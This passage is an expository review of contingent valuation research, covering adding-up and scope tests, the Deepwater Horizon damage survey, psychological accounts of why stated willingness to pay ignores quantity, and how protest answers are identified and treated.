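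The critics had meanwhile run their own adding-up test with a version of the Oklahoma questionnaire. *An Adding-up Test on Contingent Valuations of River and Lake Quality* (Desvousges, Mathews and Train, 2015) reports the results. BP paid for the work. One group voted on the whole package of improvements, and four other groups each voted on one further part of it, at costs ranging from $10 to $405. By the Turnbull estimator, the whole package was worth $201 and the four parts together $610, about three times as much. Desvousges and colleagues concluded that either the method had not obtained truthful answers or people's true preferences do not fit standard theory.

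In a 2020 comment in Ecological Economics, Whitehead made two main objections. One was that the survey had not set up the conditions of the test, because it did not describe the earlier parts as already provided and paid for. Respondents would then have valued each part as if it came first, and under the theory the values of the parts should add up to more than the value of the whole.

Desvousges and colleagues replied that they had told respondents about the earlier parts. Kling and Phaneuf also describe the questionnaire as designed to convey the conditions for the test, so Whitehead's objection on this point seems weak. His objection about the payments is stronger, but the payments can't explain the result. A household that has $5,000 a year free to spend and has paid $200 for the earlier parts has 4 percent less to spend, whereas the sum of the four values would have to fall by two-thirds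 to match the value of the whole. Desvousges and colleagues estimated the effect of income and found it far too small to matter. They also point out that if a sum above the value of the whole counts as passing, every survey that is insensitive to scope will pass.

Whitehead also objected to the quality of the data. Only 172 people, from an inexpensive internet panel that anyone could join, voted on the whole package, and more of them said yes at $80 (69 percent) than at $45 (61 percent). The result also depended on how he analysed the votes. When he used a logit curve that allowed only positive values, the parts were worth $680 more than the whole, and the data failed the test. When he allowed negative values, the gap was $168 and no longer statistically significant. The medians from a logarithmic model also passed.

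Desvousges and colleagues listed twelve mistakes in their reply. In the most serious, Whitehead had added the medians of the four parts and got $359, but the median of a sum is not the sum of the medians when a few people have very high values. Desvousges and colleagues simulated the sum for each person and got a median of $4,904, about 24 times the median for the whole. They also thought it implausible that many people would need compensation for a cleanup, as the model with negative values implies. But $4,904 is strange too, since nobody in the survey had voted on a price above $405. The logarithmic model gives an infinite mean for these data, so neither side can get a believable value from it.

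Whitehead conceded another of the twelve in *They doth protest too much, methinks* (2024). He had treated two values as equal because their confidence intervals overlapped, although a direct test showed a significant difference (t = 2.44). He then recalculated the intervals by a method that does not force them to be symmetrical. With only positive values allowed, the whole is worth $434, with a 95 percent interval from $234 to $2,062. The parts add up to $1,114, which lies inside that interval.

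This does not show that the values add up, because an interval that wide would also contain a total four times the value of the whole. The original Oklahoma survey, with in-person interviews and a larger sample, produced a corresponding estimate of $279, with an interval from $245 to $328. An adding-up test with data of that quality could have settled much of the argument, and Whitehead's criticism of the data is a good reason to run one.

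### Whether anything adds up

If a better survey also failed the adding-up test, Desvousges and colleagues could blame contingent valuation only by assuming that people's values add up when they make real purchases. The restaurant vouchers are evidence against this assumption, and Kling and Phaneuf cite a later experiment in which people spent real money on several units of the same private good and their values again didn't add up. Kling and Phaneuf conclude that economists can't learn much about surveys from the test until researchers find a setting in which people pass it.

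This does little to help defenders of contingent valuation, because a government that adds up inconsistent values for separate projects gets the wrong total whether the fault lies with the survey or with the people answering it. If the fault lies with the people, better interviewing will not remove it. Kahneman and colleagues expect this, and say it would be "a major surprise" if stated values reliably added up.

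Whitehead's alternative has to assume that the value of the good really falls as steeply as the elasticity implies. This may be reasonable for a few lakes close together, but it needs separate evidence for each good. An elasticity calculated from the survey can't provide that evidence, because a respondent who is nearly satisfied with 2,000 birds and one who has ignored the number give the same answers.

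### Deepwater Horizon

In April 2010 a blowout at BP's Deepwater Horizon well released 134 million gallons of oil into the Gulf of Mexico, twelve times as much as the Exxon Valdez had spilled. The federal government commissioned a valuation survey from a team that included Richard Bishop and Richard Carson. The team spent more than three years designing it, and interviewers questioned 3,656 people at home in 2013 and 2014. The interviewers told respondents to expect another such spill within 15 years and asked them to vote on whether to pay a one-time tax for a programme that would prevent the harm from it.

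The team randomly assigned people to one of two descriptions of the harm. The smaller description covered oiled marshes, dead birds and lost recreation trips, which scientists had documented early on. The larger description added harm to dolphins, deep-water corals, snails, young fish and young sea turtles. The table gives the share who voted for the programme at each tax amount.

| Description of the harm | $15 | $65 | $135 | $265 | $435 |
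|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller set | 52.2% | 43.5% | 35.6% | 28.3% | 24.2% |
| Larger set | 57.7% | 48.8% | 38.0% | 34.6% | 28.1% |

Support falls as the tax rises and is higher for the larger set at every tax level. The lower bound on mean willingness to pay was $136 for the smaller set and $153 for the larger. Multiplying the larger figure by about 113 million households gives $17.2 billion. The smaller figure would have given $15.3 billion.

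Bishop's team considered this a pass. They argued that a conventional model of choice, with minimal assumptions, requires only that support not rise with the tax and that people prefer a programme that prevents more harm. Across all five taxes, 42 percent voted for the programme with the larger set and 37 percent for the one with the smaller, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. The difference in dollars is less certain. Its 95 percent interval, calculated from the published standard errors, runs from about −$1 to $35, so the larger set is probably worth at most a quarter more than the smaller. Conversable Economist's *Contingent valuation and the Deepwater Horizon spill* (2018) describes willingness to pay for the larger set as higher but "not a whole lot larger".

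Nobody can calculate a proper scope elasticity, because the two sets differ in kind and not in the amount of one thing. Counting the types of harm, which rise from three to eight, gives an elasticity of 0.12. That is within Whitehead's range but below both thresholds that Burrows and colleagues suggested. The elasticity would reach 0.2 only if the larger set counted as at most 80 percent larger than the smaller one, and 0.5 only if it counted as at most 27 percent larger. Someone who cares mainly about birds and beaches might well consider the difference that small, but someone who cares about dolphins probably would not.

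The $17 difference meets the adding-up standard if people would pay $17 to protect the dolphins, corals, snails, fish and turtles once they had paid to protect everything else. If they would pay $100, the survey results are inconsistent. The team did not ask a third group this question, so we don't know whether the difference meets the standard.

It would also have been hard to write a believable question for that group. A programme that stops an oil spill protects the birds and the dolphins together, so respondents would have had to imagine one that had already saved the marshes and birds but left the dolphins in the oil. The same problem affects the two groups that did vote, because both were offered a way to prevent the same spill. People who heard only about marshes, birds and lost trips may have assumed the oil would kill other animals too. If many did, the two groups were valuing nearly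 the same thing, and a difference of $17 is not surprising.

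## Rival explanations of insensitivity to quantity

A misunderstanding may explain why the two groups in the Deepwater Horizon survey gave such similar values, but economists and psychologists have proposed several other reasons why stated values rise so little with quantity. In some explanations, people value the good but the survey measures that value badly, while in others they have no price for the survey to measure. Researchers can test these explanations against each other only where they predict different results.

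### Misunderstanding, doubt and having enough

Carson attributes most insensitivity to poor description. Respondents may have in mind a larger or smaller good than the researcher does, or treat a vaguely described good as a symbol of something bigger. They may also measure it differently, for example as a share of a bird population when the researcher is counting birds. If this is the whole problem, better descriptions should fix it. Carson points out that survey respondents can be very attentive to wording. In a 1951 experiment, 82 percent agreed that something "should" be done to make it easier to pay doctors' bills, but only 63 percent agreed that something "might" be done. But people who are this attentive to wording may still overlook the difference between 20,000 birds and 200,000 if they see only one of the numbers. More information doesn't always help. Kahneman and colleagues cite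 three studies in which reminding people of substitutes, or of what they already had, hardly changed their answers.

People may also doubt that anyone can deliver a large programme. If this doubt explains the insensitivity, people who think the large and small programmes equally likely to succeed should respond normally to quantity. Lopes and Kipperberg's Arctic data partly fit this, since the response to scope improved once they allowed for perceived chances of success. But doubt would have to be extreme to explain the bird study. If people value 200,000 birds a hundred times as much as 2,000 and multiply that value by the chance of success, they would have to think the larger programme about 90 times less likely to work to offer only 10 percent more for it. That much doubt is implausible for a programme that puts nets over ponds.

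If either explanation is right, people do value the good, but the survey has measured the value of something else, such as the good they imagined or an uncertain chance of getting it. Satiation instead implies that the survey is accurate and people don't want much more of the good. Bishop describes an example from northern Wisconsin, where Heberlein and colleagues surveyed people about the wolf population, which was about 200. People would pay more to raise the number to 300 than to 800, and further questions showed that many feared for their pets, their livestock and the deer.

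Of these explanations, only satiation predicts that people will offer little for more of a good when they already have some. But Baron reports that in Diamond's wilderness study, people who were told that one or two areas were already safe offered just as much for the next one. Carson disputes such comparisons because they assume that the areas are equally valuable.

Satiation also predicts that compensation should rise faster than the number of goods lost, as with the household that loses its clean lakes one at a time. But when Baron and Greene asked people what they would accept for losing goods, the compensation for two was less than twice the compensation for one. So satiation explains the case of the wolves well, but it can't be the general explanation.

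### Buying a good feeling

Kahneman and Knetsch proposed that people who answer contingent valuation questions are buying moral satisfaction. Giving $20 to rescue birds may feel about as good whether 2,000 or 200,000 are in danger, so the amount people offer need not depend on the number of birds. If so, people should offer the most money to the causes they find most satisfying to support. Kahneman and Knetsch asked about satisfaction and willingness to pay for a range of causes and found this pattern.

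Nickerson objected that group averages cannot show how individuals behave. Suppose ten people all expect more satisfaction from helping whales than from helping mushrooms. All ten would pay $10 for the mushrooms, but nine would pay only $5 for the whales, while the tenth would pay $500. The average payment is $54.50 for the whales and $10 for the mushrooms, so payment seems to follow satisfaction, although nine of the ten would pay less for the cause they expect to find more satisfying.

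Kahneman and colleagues reply that they checked some of their later data for such people, who did not drive the results. They also cite a study in which 190 people valued five environmental goods in dollars and on rating scales. The median correlation between a person's ratings and dollar answers was 0.51. But on those scales people rated the importance and seriousness of the problem and the value of using the good or knowing it exists. The study therefore shows that individuals pay more for what they rate highly, but it is not evidence that they are paying for satisfaction.

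Many economists thought the motive irrelevant. "I call my utility 'jolly'," wrote Harrison (1992) in *Valuing public goods with the contingent valuation method*, adding that what Kahneman and Knetsch called theirs was their own business. On this view, if a person would really give up $20 for a programme, its value to that person is $20, and calling the benefit "moral satisfaction" doesn't help predict behaviour. Harrison is right that a moral motive doesn't disqualify an answer. But the hypothesis does make a prediction if the satisfaction comes from giving and doesn't depend on how many birds are saved. The survey then couldn't help a government decide how many ponds to cover with nets, because covering a few would provide the same satisfaction as covering all of them.

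Kahneman and Knetsch borrowed the phrase "warm glow" from the economist James Andreoni, who developed the idea in *Impure Altruism and Donations to Public Goods* (1990) to explain charity. Standard theory implied that government spending on a cause would fully displace private gifts to it, but it does not. Andreoni suggested that donors also enjoy the act of giving.

Bishop separates the two motives with an example about grizzly bears. Suppose a woman gives $20 to protect them and another donor reduces their gift by $20, so the bears gain nothing. Any value she still places on the chance to give is warm glow. If she instead gives nothing and someone else adds $20, any value she places on that is concern for the bears.

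Andreoni's warm glow, the pleasure of contributing, would lead people to value a large and a small programme equally only if they cared nothing for the bears. Bishop concludes that warm glow rarely explains a failed scope test, and that surveys should count it as part of the value. This is correct as far as it goes, but warm glow can still weaken the response to quantity. Suppose the household that would pay $30 for one clean lake and $60 for four also gets $50 worth of pleasure from contributing to either programme. It would then pay $80 and $110, and its scope elasticity would fall from 0.5 to 0.23. The difference is still $30, but if the glow varies from person to person, that variation adds noise that makes the difference harder to detect.

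Some critics of contingent valuation used "warm glow" differently, to mean that respondents enjoy supporting a good cause in an interview because it costs them nothing. Bishop calls this the good feelings hypothesis and counts the experiments with restaurant vouchers and orange juice as evidence against it. Bishop also asks why Kahneman and Knetsch's first group stopped seeking good feelings when it reached disaster preparedness. This objection is weaker because the group was only dividing up its first answer.

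Baron and Greene tested whether people were treating the question as a request for a donation. They told respondents that the size of the programme was fixed and that it would go ahead only if more than half of them were willing to pay their share of its cost. This made respondents no more sensitive to quantity. If pleasure in giving were the cause, people should be sensitive to quantity when they rate how important a problem is, since a rating gives nothing to anyone, but their ratings were insensitive to quantity too.

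People may get less of a warm glow from paying a tax than from making a gift. Guagnano, Dietz and Stern (1994), in *Willingness to Pay for Public Goods*, found that a psychological model of altruism explained what people said they would pay for environmental quality, except when the payment was a tax. Bishop knows of only one experiment on whether people get a warm glow from paying taxes, and it found none.

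### Subtracting the glow

Nunes and Schokkaert (2001), in *Warm Glow and Embedding in Contingent Valuation*, tried to measure each person's warm glow and remove it. They used 1,678 interviews from a Portuguese survey about keeping commercial tourism out of the Alentejo Natural Park. Separate groups would pay an average of 9,800 escudos to protect the park's wilderness areas, 7,600 to protect its recreation areas, and 9,300 to protect both, so the survey failed the scope test.

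Respondents also said how far they agreed with 26 statements, for example that they were happy with themselves whenever they gave to a national fundraising campaign. From the answers, the researchers calculated scores for warm glow, for interest in using natural areas and for concern that nature should exist. For each programme they then fitted an equation of the form

ln(WTP) = δ × glow score + the effects of other characteristics,

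and calculated what each person would pay with the glow score of a "Mr. Scrooge", who completely disagrees with all five of the main warm-glow statements. The resulting "dry" values were about 2,700 and 3,500 escudos for the single programmes and 6,000 for both together. They passed the scope test and very nearly added up.

This success depends on differences in δ, which was 0.54 for the wilderness, 0.45 for the recreation areas and 0.24 for the joint programme. Because the equation uses logarithms, lowering the glow score cuts WTP by a percentage that increases with δ. The correction therefore removed almost two-thirds of the combined value of the single programmes but only about a third of the value of the joint one. Yet Nunes and Schokkaert found no significant difference between the three values of δ. If δ is the same for all three, removing the glow shrinks every value by roughly the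 same percentage. Halving the original averages, for instance, gives 4,900, 3,800 and 4,650 escudos. The joint programme is then still worth less than the wilderness alone, and the two single programmes together are worth nearly twice as much as the joint one.

The statements may also have measured more than pleasure in giving. One of them mentions contributing to the protection of the environment, so a person who rejects it may care less about parks. People asked for a donation offered about as much as people asked for a tax, or slightly less, which is odd if much of the value came from the joy of giving. Nunes and Schokkaert call their results on scope and adding up provisional. The survey shows that people who like giving to good causes state higher values, but it doesn't show that this is why the values did not vary with the size of the programme.

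### Attitudes expressed in dollars

Kahneman later moved from moral satisfaction to a broader theory, that people answer a WTP question by expressing an attitude in dollars. An attitude is a liking or disliking for something, which people can also express by smiling, voting, donating or ticking a box. If the theory is right, dollar answers should rank causes in much the same order as answers to questions that don't involve paying, and should depend more on how people feel about the problem than on how much the programme would achieve.

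Kahneman and Ritov (1994), in *Determinants of Stated Willingness to Pay for Public Goods*, tested this on 1,441 visitors to a science museum in San Francisco. They wrote a newspaper-style headline and a one-sentence remedy for each of 37 public issues, such as pollution threatening the peregrine falcon. Each visitor answered only one kind of question about a selection of the issues. Some said what they would donate, and others rated their support for government action, the importance of the problem, or the satisfaction they would get from contributing. The satisfaction question covered 19 of the issues.

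The researchers then ranked the issues by the average answer to each question. The rank correlation between donations and political support was 0.84, and between donations and importance it was 0.76, even though the people rating importance had not read about any remedy. The other correlations were between 0.84 and 0.87. When the researchers repeatedly drew new samples from the donation answers, the resulting rankings correlated with each other at 0.87, only slightly higher than the correlation between donations and political support.

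Despite these impressive correlations, the dollar answers could still be economic values. Both theories predict similar rankings, because someone who thinks the rain forest more important than Spanish moss would pay more to protect it. The small range of the averages, from $2.24 for the moss to $23.96 for the rain forest, is better evidence that people weren't naming prices, though the researchers had counted every answer above $100 as $100. Carson replies to this kind of criticism that estimates from other surveys range from 65 cents for a plan to let Florida anglers catch more of one fish to $5,000 for an arthritis treatment.

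Experiments that changed the headlines or remedies test the theory better. Visitors who read that 20 toxic waste dumps might be leaking would give $20 to clean up all 20 and $21 to clean up four. Visitors would give $4.97 to help sea turtles on the Mexican coast but only $3.48 to help the coast's reptiles, which include the turtles. We would expect this if people respond to their feelings about turtles and reptiles. But a person reading one line about reptiles may not think of turtles, so poor description could also explain the result. Kahneman and Ritov accept that their headlines are much sketchier than a proper survey, but they think practitioners should have to show that longer descriptions remove these problems.

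### From one bird to a sum of money

Kahneman and colleagues explain insensitivity to quantity by what they call valuation by prototype. A respondent reads that 20,000 birds drown in oil ponds every year. It is hard to picture 20,000 birds, so the respondent pictures one, exhausted, soaked in black oil and unable to get out. The strength of the feeling this image produces depends on the bird and the way it is dying. The respondent then picks a sum of money that seems to match the feeling. The number of birds does not affect the sum, because the image would have been the same for 2,000 or 200,000.

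This explanation, unlike warm glow or doubt about delivery, predicts that people will also neglect quantity in judgments that involve no money and no good cause. Kahneman and colleagues cite experiments in which people judged painful medical procedures and other unpleasant experiences. People seemed to judge each episode by a typical moment and gave little weight to its length. Adding a period of milder pain at the end could even make the episode seem less bad.

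The theory also predicts that people who do notice the quantity will treat it as one more consideration, as a patient might think that a procedure was painful but at least it was short. Kahneman and Ritov tested this in unpublished experiments about animals in a coastal preserve, varying both the species and the percentage by which its population had fallen. Some people rated the importance of the problem, and others said how much of a $40 contribution to a general environmental fund they would divert to that species.

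If people valued each animal and multiplied by the number lost, a steeper decline would add more to the value for a species they loved than for one they cared little about. In fact it added about the same amount to both:

value = appeal of the species + size of the decline, instead of appeal × decline.

The pattern held nearly perfectly for both the ratings and the amounts of money. Both scales had an upper limit, which may have compressed the answers for the most popular animals. Still, neither satiation nor poor description gives a particular reason to expect addition, so this is some of the best evidence for the psychological account.

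### Coral reefs and myeloma

People usually judge a thing against others of its kind. They call a bald eagle big and a subcompact car small, although the car is much larger. Kahneman and colleagues thought that people value public goods the same way, and that putting two different kinds of good side by side would change the values people gave them.

Respondents considered damage to coral reefs from cyanide fishing and a rise among the elderly in multiple myeloma, a bone marrow cancer. They evaluated one problem by itself, then saw the other and evaluated it with both in mind. Half of the table below gives the separate evaluations, and the other half gives the joint ones.

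| Average answer | Reefs, seen first | Myeloma, seen first | Reefs, seen second | Myeloma, seen second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Importance (0 to 6) | 3.78 | 3.24 | 3.62 | 4.26 |
| Satisfaction from contributing (0 to 6) | 3.54 | 2.84 | 3.24 | 4.18 |
| Willingness to pay | $45 | $69 | $59 | $109 |

Seen alone, reef damage seemed a serious ecological problem and myeloma a fairly minor health problem, so the reefs got higher ratings. When people saw both, they gave priority to human health and the order reversed. The dollar answers did not reverse, because myeloma was already ahead when people saw only one problem, but seeing both about doubled its lead, from $24 to $50. Differences in what a word like "important" means for reefs and diseases can't easily explain that increase, because a dollar is the same in both cases.

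Kahneman and Ritov had earlier found a reversal that involved money. When visitors said what they would donate to each of several causes, 46 offered more for the reefs, 20 more for myeloma and 46 the same for both. But when others had to choose which of the two programmes would survive a budget cut, 60 chose myeloma and 50 the reefs. Across seven such pairs, 41 percent of those who offered different amounts favoured the health or safety programme, compared with 66 percent of those who had to choose. Kahneman and Ritov found no such reversals when both problems in a pair were of the same kind.

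However, someone with stable values could give more to the reefs because governments and insurers already pay for cancer treatment, and still want to keep the cancer programme if one of the two had to be cut. Kahneman and Ritov themselves suspect that many visitors refused to donate towards toxic spills, which ranked as the most important issue, because they thought taxpayers weren't responsible for the spills.

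### Importance without quantity

Baron and Greene think people base their answers on how important a type of good seems to them, regardless of its quantity. Most people will say that life is more important than money without asking how much life or how much money. This explanation doesn't require a gift or a vivid image. It predicts that people will give similar figures even when a change in the question should make the figures very different.

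Baron and Greene asked people how much they would pay for a car safety device per death prevented among a million drivers. People gave the same price per death whether the device prevented one death or ten, which implies that they would pay ten times as much for the device that prevented ten. But when people price the whole device, they offer much less than ten times as much. They seem to have had a figure in mind for road safety and to have given it whether the question asked for a price per death or per device. Neither satiation nor warm glow explains this, because the device and the total payment are the same under either question.

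Baron describes similar results from other researchers. New Zealanders rated government services that ranged in cost from the national symphony orchestra, at NZ$8 million a year, to retirement income, at NZ$4,314 million. One group rated each service's total usefulness, and another its usefulness per dollar. In both groups, the ratings correlated at 0.55 with the logarithm of the service's cost, as if the groups had answered the same question. In an older study, people rated the seriousness of various kinds of death as a multiple of a standard sum of money. They gave the same multiples whether the standard was $10,000 or $1 million.

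If people neglect quantity because another feature dominates their attention, making quantity harder to ignore should make them more sensitive to it. Baron and Greene asked how much extra tax people would pay to prevent cuts in government programmes. People who had chosen the size of the cut themselves, within a given range, responded more to its size than people who had only read it. People were also more sensitive to size when they answered by naming the size of another, equally harmful cut instead of a sum of money.

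Reminding people of other goods helped a little in an experiment about medical insurance. Without a reminder, people would pay a total of $180 to cover transplants and expensive cancer treatments when they valued the two separately, but $155 when they valued them together. After seeing the full range of cover, they would pay $165 when valuing them separately and $163 when valuing them together.

### Whether insensitivity is inevitable

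Kahneman and colleagues call inadequate sensitivity to quantity "inevitable" in surveys that vary only the amount of one kind of good. They think it naive to expect better instructions to overcome a general rule of human judgment. They expect some response to quantity when the number stands out and people can easily tell whether it is high or low, but they claim that the response will be too small. The scope tests that surveys have passed would refute only the stronger claim that people always ignore quantity.

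Baron and Greene's results are a better argument against the view that insensitivity is inevitable, because the same kind of people became more or less sensitive depending on the task. Not every change of task helps. McFadden compared open-ended questions about wilderness areas with the yes-or-no format that the NOAA panel recommended. People would pay 57 percent more for 57 areas than for one in the open-ended version, but only 34 percent more in the yes-or-no version. In the yes-or-no version, they also valued a single area more than three.

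Greater sensitivity to quantity does not guarantee a correct value. Kahneman and colleagues argue that people have no stable order of preferences that a survey could use to determine a price. They compare measuring the economic value of the whooping crane to measuring the physical properties of the ether, a substance physicists no longer believe exists. They also point out that the amounts people offer are easily changed. In one experiment, people who were first asked whether they would pay $5 to save 50,000 seabirds a year went on to offer an average of $20, while those first asked about $400 offered an average of $143.

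They would still use the public's attitudes, but not its dollar answers, to place new cases of environmental damage on a scale of reference cases, similar to the one the NOAA panel wanted.

Baron thinks it is too early to give up on measurement. A person may care about the lives of wild animals but have no idea how an oil spill affects sea otters. They then have to guess how that concern applies, so their answer is a poor measure of a real value, and better questions could improve the measure. Baron suggests asking people how their willingness to pay changes over a range of quantities, instead of asking about one.

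Both sides expect people to neglect quantity in an ordinary survey, so more failed scope tests would not settle the disagreement. It would help to compare the dollar values that result from different ways of making people attend to quantity. If the values matched, it would be reasonable to think that people had a value and that the ordinary question had missed it. Baron and Greene asked about road safety in two ways. They gave some people a risk reduction and asked for a price, and gave others a price and asked for a risk reduction. The two versions implied very different prices for the same reduction in risk.

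## Protest answers and how analysts treat them

Baron and Greene's respondents tried to name a price, but other people give protest answers. A protest answer is a zero, refusal or vote by which a respondent rejects something about the question instead of reporting what the good is worth to them. For example, someone who wants a marsh restored may offer nothing because they think the company that drained it should pay. Economists call this a protest zero, to distinguish it from the true zero of someone who doesn't care about the marsh.

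Protests are harder to identify in a referendum question because nobody writes down a zero. A no vote from someone who resents the tax looks the same as one from someone who finds the price too high. People who choose "don't know" may be protesting, undecided or nearly indifferent. Those who abandon the questionnaire give no reason. In *Protest Bidders in Contingent Valuation*, Halstead, Luloff and Stevens say that protest bias also comes from people who don't take part because they disapprove of the survey, and from people who name absurdly high sums.

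Frey and Pirscher (2019), in *Distinguishing protest responses in contingent valuation*, found most of these reactions in a German survey about farm animals. Of the 2,672 people who responded, 1,012 did not complete the questionnaire. Twenty entered sums such as 9,999,999 euro cents.

### Asking people why they refused

To tell true zeros from protests, researchers ask people who would not pay to explain why, either by choosing from a list or in their own words. Atkinson, Morse-Jones and colleagues (2012), in *‘When to Take “No” for an Answer’?*, counted a zero as true if the person was indifferent to the issue, had better uses for the money or could not afford to pay, since someone with no money to spare really would give up nothing. They counted "government should pay", "I need more information" and complaints about a water company's profits as protests.

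The same method works for votes. *Long-term evolution of preferences for conservation projects in the Seto Inland Sea* (Uehara, Tsuge and Ota, 2018) compared internet surveys from 1998 and 2015 in which Japanese respondents said whether they would make a one-off donation towards restoring the coast. A no vote counted as valid if the respondent thought the amount was too high, but as a protest if the respondent supported the project and was "against contributing to a fund" or did not feel personally responsible for funding it.

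These questions work only if people know their reasons and report them honestly. Someone who is short of money may prefer to blame the government, and someone who dislikes the tax may also have little interest in the marsh. Most surveys also put the question only to people who refuse to pay, so they miss those who have the same objections but agree to pay anyway. Frey and Pirscher asked nearly everyone and found that 8.7 percent of their sample gave a protest reason and answered zero to at least one of four questions, while 32.3 percent gave a protest reason regardless of the sum they named.

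### One reason, two codes

Researchers have no agreed rule for which reasons count as protests. Rankin and Robinson (2018), in *Accounting for Protest Zeros in Contingent Valuation Studies*, reviewed 38 surveys and found near-agreement that objections to taxation are protests, but conflicting treatment of many other reasons. Jorgensen, Wilson and Heberlein (2001), in *Fairness in the Contingent Valuation of Environmental Public Goods*, counted "they already pay enough" as a protest, whereas Frey and Pirscher did not count "I already pay enough for food" as one.

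| Reason for not paying | Treated as a true zero by | Treated as a protest by |
|---|---|---|
| I already pay enough | Frey and Pirscher | Jorgensen and colleagues |
| I can't afford it | most studies in Rankin and Robinson | one study in the same review |
| I am against the programme itself | a study of adding folate to flour, in the same review | Uehara and colleagues |
| The question is too difficult | a health study in the same review | Frey and Pirscher |

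Some of these choices are hard to defend. A respondent who gives opposition to the coastal programme itself as their reason may simply not want it, which would make their "no" a valid vote. But some who chose the same reason explained that they doubted the project would work, and they may well have wanted a restored coast.

"The polluter should pay" is a difficult answer to classify. Collins and Rosenberger (2007) expect people to ask why they should pay to clean up a problem that someone else created. An analyst who wants to know what a clean river is worth learns little from this objection, and so has a reason to call it a protest. But if the survey stands in for a vote on a clean-up tax, a no counts as a valid answer whatever the voter's reason. In *Protest Responses in Contingent Valuation*, Jorgensen, Syme and colleagues (1999) describe a dispute over this issue, in which the definition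 of a protest depends on whether the researcher thinks of the survey as a market or as a referendum. They add that the meaning of a protest may also vary with the good being valued.

### How common protests are

Meyerhoff and Liebe (2010), in *Determinants of protest responses in environmental valuation*, collected 254 samples from 157 studies. The average share of protesters in a sample was 17.7 percent, the median was 16.1 percent and the highest was 59.3 percent. Protests were more common with open-ended questions and entrance fees. They were less common when the payment was a surcharge on an existing bill, such as a water bill, than when it was a tax.

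That study could compare surveys but not the respondents within each one. *A Meta-study Investigating the Sources of Protest Behaviour in Stated Preference Surveys* (Meyerhoff, Mørkbak and Olsen, 2014) used the full data from 38 surveys with 52,935 respondents, about 11 percent of whom protested. The share ranged from almost zero in a survey about apples and honey to 56 percent in one about protecting the Wadden Sea coast from rising water.

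The original researchers had classed about 44 percent of the people unwilling to pay as protesters, but this figure was 1 percent in a Scottish survey about water quality (2 people out of 208) and 99 percent in a Polish one about tap water (132 out of 134). Scots and Poles are unlikely to differ this much in how they feel about paying for water, so much of the gap probably comes from the follow-up questions and the coding, which Meyerhoff and colleagues used unchanged.

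They then estimated how various characteristics change the odds of a protest, holding the others constant. An odds ratio of 2, for example, would raise the share protesting from 10 percent to about 18 percent. These are the statistically significant results for which the size is easiest to interpret:

| Characteristic | Odds ratio |
|---|---|
| Good not sold in markets (choice experiments only) | 5.33 |
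| Open-ended question, compared with a choice experiment | 1.68 |
| Children in the household | 1.15 |
| Each additional year of age | 1.01 |
| Respondent uses the good | 0.76 |
| Internet survey | 0.45 |

Longer descriptions of the good were also associated with fewer protests. Meyerhoff and colleagues call this effect small, but their estimate is per additional word. If it holds for longer additions, 500 extra words would cut the odds of a protest answer by roughly 40 percent. Sex, income and the use of a tax as the payment method made no significant difference.

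People therefore protest more about goods they don't use or can't buy, as one might expect with unfamiliar goods. The large figure for non-market goods needs care, though, because it disappeared when Meyerhoff and colleagues looked only at people unwilling to pay. More people refuse to pay for such goods, but those who refuse are no more likely to give a protest reason. The researchers also used only surveys that they or willing colleagues already had, and more than 70 percent of the respondents had answered online.

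The characteristics of protesters vary between surveys. Older people protested more in these surveys but less in Frey and Pirscher's, which recruited mostly through a university mailing list. People with lower incomes protested more in Germany and Japan, while people with higher incomes protested more in Atkinson and colleagues' survey about tropical wildlife.

### People who prefer not to vote

The NOAA panel wanted respondents to be able to decline to vote, which gives analysts another group to classify. In *Revisiting Opt-Out Responses and Consequentiality in Contingent Valuation*, Hwang and Petrolia (2025) studied two wetland restoration surveys that included the option "I prefer not to vote". In the Louisiana survey, 45 percent voted yes, 29 percent voted no and 26 percent opted out. In the Florida survey, 64 percent voted yes, 21 percent voted no and 15 percent opted out.

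In both surveys, people who doubted that their answers would affect anything were more likely to opt out than to vote yes. In Louisiana they were also more likely to opt out than to vote no. So "don't know" is often a poor description of these people, who may know they want the wetlands restored but see no point in voting.

Earlier researchers disagreed about whether to count such people as noes. Hwang and Petrolia cite a 1998 experiment by Carson and others in which adding the option did not change the share of yes votes, which suggests that those who chose it would otherwise have voted no. A 2009 study found that people who chose the option were more like yes voters than no voters. In Hwang and Petrolia's own data, these people differed from yes voters in both Louisiana and Florida. They also clearly differed from no voters in Louisiana, but the evidence for this was weaker in Florida.

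Dropping the protest answers barely changed the estimates. Mean WTP in Louisiana was $1,370 with them and $1,424 without them, and in Florida it was $3,530 with them and $3,595 without them. This is limited reassurance, because the model that includes them treats opting out as a separate choice and still estimates WTP by comparing yes votes with no votes. Counting them as no votes would lower support in Louisiana from 60 percent to 45 percent.

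### What happens to the average

The usual advice, repeated in a guide by the European research project MARBEFES (2026), is still to drop protesters and keep true zeros. Suppose that 100 people answer a survey, of whom 60 would pay $50 each, 20 give true zeros and 20 protest. Mean WTP is $30 ($3,000/100) if the analyst counts the protests as zeros, and $37.50 ($3,000/80) if the analyst drops them. A programme that costs $35 per household would therefore pass a cost-benefit test only if the analyst drops the protests.

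Neither figure avoids making an assumption about the protesters. If their true average is v, the mean for all 100 people is

30 + 0.2v.

Suppose 20% of respondents give protest answers and the rest value the good at $37.50 on average. Analysts who count the protest answers as zeros assume that protesters value the good at $0. Analysts who drop those answers and apply the remaining average to the whole population assume that protesters value it at $37.50, like everyone else. If protesters actually value it at $10 on average, the population average is $32, and if they value it at $60, the population average is $42.

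Excluding protest answers can have little effect on the average. Frey and Pirscher asked how much more people would pay for a kilo of pork, then priced at €4.95, if pigs had an extra square metre of space. The average was €2.89. It rose to €3.09 when they excluded people who gave both a protest reason and a zero, and to €3.01 when they excluded everyone who gave a protest reason. The second exclusion removed almost four times as many people but changed the average less, because many of those who objected were still willing to pay. Excluding unusually high answers had a much larger effect, lowering the average to €2.10.

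Dropping protest answers is also a problem when people vote yes or no at a stated price. If 50 of 100 people vote yes and 20 of the 50 no votes are protests, dropping the protests raises support from 50 percent to 62.5 percent. Analysts seldom ask yes voters whether they object to anything, so the correction can usually only raise support.

### Estimating what protesters would have paid

A selection model tries to correct for differences between protesters and everyone else. It assumes that a person answers the question, instead of protesting, if c + u is above zero, and that their WTP is m + e. The analyst predicts c and m from recorded characteristics such as age and income, while u and e stand for everything the survey did not record. If the things that make people willing to answer also make them value the good more, u and e are correlated, and those who answer are a biased sample. Their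 average WTP is

m + ρ × σ × φ(c)/Φ(c),

where ρ is the correlation, σ is the standard deviation of e, and φ(c) and Φ(c) are the height of the standard bell curve at c and the area to its left. The analyst estimates c from who protests, then uses the last term to work back to m, the average for everyone.

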